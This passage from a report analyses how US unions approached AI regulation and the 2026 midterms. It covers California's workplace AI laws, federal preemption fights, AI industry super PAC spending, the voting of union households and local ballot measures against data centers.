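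Even specialists sometimes group the two kinds of law together. Fisher Phillips' *Employer Guide to California's New Workplace Laws Coming in 2026* listed SB 53 first among 11 new "workplace laws." SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work for AI developers, but it would not help the warehouse worker in Fresno. If her employer's software used an OpenAI model, SB 53 would apply to OpenAI's handling of catastrophic risks, while SB 947 would apply to the warehouse's decision to fire her.

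### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could use preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, to cancel much of what unions had won in the states. It came close in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The AFL-CIO opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

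The House's wording covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models. SB 947 uses the same term for the software it regulates, so California probably could not have enforced the law until 2035. A narrower federal law that covered only the developers of powerful models could override SB 53 without affecting SB 947. The definition in a preemption bill therefore matters as much to unions as whether the bill passes.

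In December 2025, Trump tried another approach, signing an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some states at risk of losing federal broadband money. The AFL-CIO opposed this too. AFSCME's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution its executive board submitted to the union's August convention, described the order as an attempt to preempt "virtually all" state and local AI laws. An executive order cannot do that by itself, because only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can override a state law. But a small state might drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or protect its broadband money.

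The AFSCME resolution committed the union to fighting preemption and supporting state and local laws. It also accused technology companies of lobbying Trump and Congress against such laws. Companies understandably object to having to follow different rules in 50 states. This objection is strongest for developers that sell the same model everywhere and weaker for employers, who already deal with different state rules on wages, breaks and layoffs.

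The administration preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, the day before Newsom signed the workplace bills, Trump announced that technology leaders had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Shuler contrasted the accord with California's new laws. A promise by AI developers would not bind the warehouses, hospitals and call centers that use their products.

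Unions wanted Congress to act. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute was working with the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labor, and two other groups on a series of proposals for federal law. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* was the second in the series, after one on improving unemployment insurance. A federal law could set minimum protections and let states go further, as SB 947 lets California's cities do. Such a law would help workers in states with no AI rules without taking away protections that California's workers already had.

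## November 2026: what the midterms showed

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026, and union families voted for them by a wide margin. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voter anger over data centers helped shape some of the most important races. But the AFL-CIO talked more about prices than about AI in the fall, and so did most voters when pollsters asked what mattered to them.

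### The fall campaign

Shuler opened the final stretch of the campaign on September 1 with her annual State of the Unions address. She talked about the cost of living, executive pay, Trump's war with Iran and the billionaires financing congressional campaigns, according to *State of the Unions* (Gruenberg, 2026). She cited a new poll in which 94% of workers said costs were too high, and summed up her members' view of the economy as "shit's too expensive." Gruenberg's account of the speech does not mention AI.

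She still blamed both parties, as she had in April and June, but now she complained about corporate money. She said too many Democrats "cozy up to the same corporations we're fighting on the picket lines."

In October the Swedish labor magazine Arbetsvärlden described a clash between Shuler and Trump over AI (*Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet*, 2026). Shuler had called AI the biggest single threat to working people, and Trump had dismissed such warnings as a bluff. Trump had also said that towns refusing data centers were choosing to fall behind and be poor. The magazine took Shuler's words from an undated press event, and they closely match her National Press Club speech in April, so the two were probably not answering each other.

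The federation relied on personal contact in the fall. Shuler said unions could not match the billionaires' television ads and would respond with "people talking to people." By the federation's count, its volunteers reached nearly 15 million voters between Labor Day and the election by visiting homes, making calls and talking to people at work (EconoTimes, *Democrats widen lead among union households in midterm elections*, 2026). Accounts of the campaign do not describe any large advertising or leaflet drive about AI.

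Endorsements did not depend on AI either. Labor Notes' *Labor Mobilized for ‘Many vs. Mighty’ Midterms* (2026) reports that the Communications Workers of America asked candidates in Texas to sign a "Contract with Working Texans," and that unions elsewhere backed challengers who refused corporate donations. The causes it lists for those challengers include Medicare for All, a higher minimum wage, union rights and taxes on the rich, but not AI.

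### What the AI industry spent

AI companies' executives and investors funded a much more expensive campaign through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

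The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws, possibly including those unions had just won in California. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

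The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and about two-fifths of that went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who helped write New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

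After that the networks became cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the campaign ended. Sledge's sources thought the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI was, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
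|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data center group | Annie Andrews (D) won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Florida, 25th District | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First; $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from Leading the Future | Sam Forstag (D) won, 51.5% to 45.7% |
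| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

These figures, from Sataua, also show why unions could not treat the pro-regulation network as an ally. In Nebraska, Public First supported Ricketts against Dan Osborn, an independent who had led a strike at Kellogg's.

Most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. These losses are weaker evidence against AI money than they seem, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans and the industry had favored them. Pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats (Rouhandeh 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). A group that backed the same candidates for reasons unrelated to AI would probably have lost most of its close races too.

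A high success rate would not have meant much either, because a super PAC can raise its rate by sending small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

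*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) often counts the two industries together, and crypto accounts for about $170 million of the $250 million. It reports that the side they supported lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by November 4. In the largest of those losses, crypto spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

### How union households voted

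Democrats won union households by 22 percentage points, according to the CNBC Voter Poll. Kamala Harris won them by 8 points in 2024, and the party led by 16 in 2020. Gruenberg (2026) reported in *AFL-CIO* the day after the election that the AFL-CIO had cited exit polls showing a 21-point lead.

The lead can change by 14 points if only seven of every 100 voters in union families switch from Republican to Democrat, because the Republicans lose seven votes and the Democrats gain seven. It could also change without anyone switching, if Republicans in these families stayed home.

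Union households cast roughly a sixth of the vote, according to the CNBC poll. Their shift from an 8-point Democratic lead to a 22-point one added about 2.3 points to the party's national margin. That is enough to decide a close race but far too little to explain the whole Democratic victory.

The shift was also large in Michigan, where Harris had won union households by 10 points. In 2026 they favored Abdul El-Sayed by 25 points in the Senate race and Jocelyn Benson by 27 in the governor's race. United Auto Workers volunteers knocked on 100,000 doors in the state and made 500,000 calls. But unions were not unanimous. The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, said he had voted for the Republican in Florida's Senate race.

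The change looks smaller next to 2022, when union members favored Democrats by 18 points (56% to 38%), according to survey estimates in IAM District 70's *Working People Key in Driving Midterm Wins*. The comparison is rough because the 2022 figure covers only union members and comes from a different survey. But some of the gain since 2024 may be a recovery from a presidential election in which Democrats did unusually badly with union families.

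### Whether the federation met its targets

The federation wanted 16 million union members and relatives to vote, but by early December it did not appear to have published a final count. Its volunteers reached 15 million voters, which is not a measure of turnout because some of those people may not have voted.

The baseline for the target is also uncertain. Accounts of the June convention compared the target with 14 million votes in the 2022 midterms, but Gruenberg's report on the September speech attributed the 14 million to 2024. The earlier date is more plausible because turnout drops sharply in midterms, so beating a presidential year by 2 million would have been a much more ambitious goal.

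The AFL-CIO's other measure was the union share of the electorate, which Gruenberg put at 15%, a "historic high." In 2022, union members made up an estimated 11% of the electorate, or 18% with their households. The 15% is therefore a big increase if it covers only members, but a decline if it includes their households. CNBC's figure of one in six, or about 17%, does include households, and suggests that the union share was close to its 2022 level.

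Polls can't establish whether 16 million voted. Roughly 110 million people voted in the 2022 midterms, and 18% of that is about 20 million, well above the AFL-CIO's figure of 14 million. The federation must be counting a narrower group, perhaps only the households its own affiliates can identify.

The AFL-CIO's count of union members who won office has a similar problem. A headline in Common Dreams' *'Blue Wave Was Union-Made'* (2026) gives the federation's figure as a record 639. But according to Mackell's *Working People Win Big on Election Day!*, Richard Trumka, then the federation's president, reported 743 after the 2018 midterms. The 2018 total may have included more local offices, but if the two counts cover the same offices, 639 was not a record.

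The individual victories are easier to verify. The winners listed by Labor Notes include Troy Jackson, a logger who defeated Senator Susan Collins in Maine; an ironworker from Ohio; a firefighters' union president from Pennsylvania; and a nurse from Wisconsin who beat a Republican incumbent. In Minnesota, every statewide candidate that labor endorsed won, according to the Minnesota AFL-CIO's *Minnesota's 2026 Election was Union-Made* (2026).

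### Where AI ranked among voters' concerns

In June, Shuler said AI would be "a key driver" of the midterms. Surveys do not support this for the country as a whole. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). At most about three in ten chose any other issue, including health care, immigration, the war and AI.

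Earlier polls had produced similar results:

- Pew Research Center found that the economy was the top issue for voters overall. Clear majorities in both parties also called the future of democracy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).
- In late October, Gallup's leading issues were the economy, health care and the war with Iran, according to Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.
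- An AP-NORC poll found that voters from both parties wanted the next Congress to concentrate on costs and Iran more than on Trump (Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026)).
- AP-NORC also found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

The last of these articles also cites a separate survey in which 72% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their own community. Both results can be true because, as with the AFL-CIO's spring poll, agreement on an issue does not show that the issue decides anyone's vote.

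Issue rankings may still understate AI's effect, because voters often experienced it as a cost. If a retired teacher in Ohio blames a data center for her higher electricity bill, she may tell a pollster that her top issue is the economy. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) found that energy bills, land use and local control were among voters' main complaints about data centers. But this undercount would mostly involve power prices. Voters would be much less likely to mistake surveillance at work and firing by software, the center of the AFL-CIO's program, for inflation.

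### Why the union vote does not show that AI mattered

EconoTimes noted that the poll of union households did not show why they voted as they did. They had many reasons besides AI, including Trump's cancellation of federal union contracts and rising prices during an unpopular war.

The federation's pre-election memo put enthusiasm among union members at 83%, up 10 points from 2022, but did not examine which issues were behind the increase, according to Gruenberg (2026), in *Voter enthusiasm among union members soars this time around*. After the election, Shuler said that the "blue wave is union-made" and that voters had chosen candidates who would lower costs, raise wages and check the administration. Her statement, as Gruenberg reported it, did not mention AI. She probably would have mentioned it if the federation had evidence that the issue had won votes.

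A comparison with nonunion voters would help a little. If they had also moved 14 points toward the Democrats, the cause would probably be something that affected everybody, such as prices. A bigger shift among union families would suggest that unions made a difference, but it would not show that AI was the reason.

The federation could have tested directly whether talking about AI influenced voters. For example, it could have divided 20,000 union households at random and had canvassers discuss AI with one half and prices with the other. It could then have compared the two groups' turnout using voting records and their choice of candidate using a follow-up survey. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the conversations about AI had any effect.

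### Data centers on the ballot

The clearest votes on an AI issue were local. Communities in 10 states voted on 41 measures about data centers, and opponents won 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

More than half of the data center measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, about as much power as 20,000 homes use. That limit still allows a hospital or bank to have a small server building but rules out the large campuses that AI companies want.

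Other measures were weaker. Some of the seven in Illinois and the one in New Jersey were advisory, so officials can ignore the results. One Wisconsin community will now require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers.

The 40-out-of-41 result isn't representative of national opinion, because measures like these usually reach the ballot in places where people are already fighting a project. Still, the results fit the broader polling. In an October survey by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

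Unions hardly appear in accounts of these votes. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution and describes them as part of a struggle that Black environmental organizers had waged for years. The AFL-CIO's internal split probably kept it out of most of these campaigns.

### Candidates who ran against data centers

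In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centers a central part of his Senate campaign and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." Brown has been close to unions for decades, and his victory shows that a labor Democrat could campaign hard against data centers and win in a state where many construction workers build them. It is unclear whether the issue won him the seat, because the race also featured $64 million of crypto money and a national swing to his party.

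South Carolina was the better test of AI money, because the money itself became an issue. Graham, the Republican, received $4.8 million from pro-AI groups, more than three times as much as any other candidate in the country, and Andrews called her "Data Center Darline." Graham lost in a normally Republican state. But Democrats also won in Texas that night, so she might have lost even without that attack.

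Unions were more visible in Texas. Gina Hinojosa, a labor lawyer and member of a Communications Workers affiliate, signed the union's contract and became the first Democrat elected governor there since 1990. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that she had called on Governor Greg Abbott to impose a moratorium on data centers until legislators could pass restrictions. The AFL-CIO had refused to support a national moratorium, but one of its affiliates worked to elect a governor who wanted one in Texas.

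James Talarico, who won the Senate race, promised to end the Texas sales tax exemption for data centers, which the research group Good Jobs First expects to cost the state about $3.3 billion. The state legislature would have to do that, since a US senator has no vote on Texas taxes, so the promise made more sense as a way to talk about priorities. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters connected the money going to data centers with their schools closing.

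Montana had the most direct contest between a union candidate and one backed by AI money. Forstag, a smokejumper (a firefighter who parachutes in to fight forest fires) and vice president of his union local, beat a Republican whom Leading the Future had supported with $590,000. Neither Sataua nor Labor Notes reports that Forstag campaigned on AI, though his opponent's AI money was an obvious target.

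### What unions asked for afterward

In the weeks after the election, unions made many requests of the new Congress, but almost none concerned AI. The American Federation of Government Employees wanted legislators to overturn Trump's orders ending collective bargaining for federal workers. AFT (2026) called the result a rejection of "corruption, cruelty, chaos and cost-of-living crisis," and its president, Randi Weingarten, asked for higher wages, affordable health care and stronger public schools. AFSCME (2026) celebrated "pro-worker majorities" in Congress.

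Even unions that had campaigned for limits on AI put other demands first. National Nurses United, which had endorsed Sanders's data center moratorium, demanded an immediate end to health care cuts. OPEIU, whose president had argued against data centers in the Guardian, joined the Machinists in calling for Chuck Schumer to step down as leader of the Senate Democrats.

The new Congress, which convenes in January 2027, will have limited power to pass the AFL-CIO's AI program because Trump can veto it. Sanders said on November 9 that Democrats should pass ambitious bills anyway. If Trump vetoed them, voters would have a reason to elect a president in 2028 who would sign them. The same approach could work for AI guardrails. Members of both parties would have to vote yes or no on a bill requiring a human to review every firing that software recommends, whereas they had never had to vote on the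 federation's broad principles.

Democrats don't need Trump's signature to block a law overriding state AI rules, or to summon executives to testify before their committees. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said technology CEOs would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas."

The AFL-CIO's position on AI for the 2028 election was still Shuler's June warning to presidential candidates. By early December there was no sign that the federation had turned this warning into a list of bills for candidates to support, or had presented specific AI demands to the new Congress. Meanwhile, the United Auto Workers and other unions were preparing for May Day 2028, when several important contracts expire, and planned to press working-class demands through strikes and contract campaigns during the presidential race.
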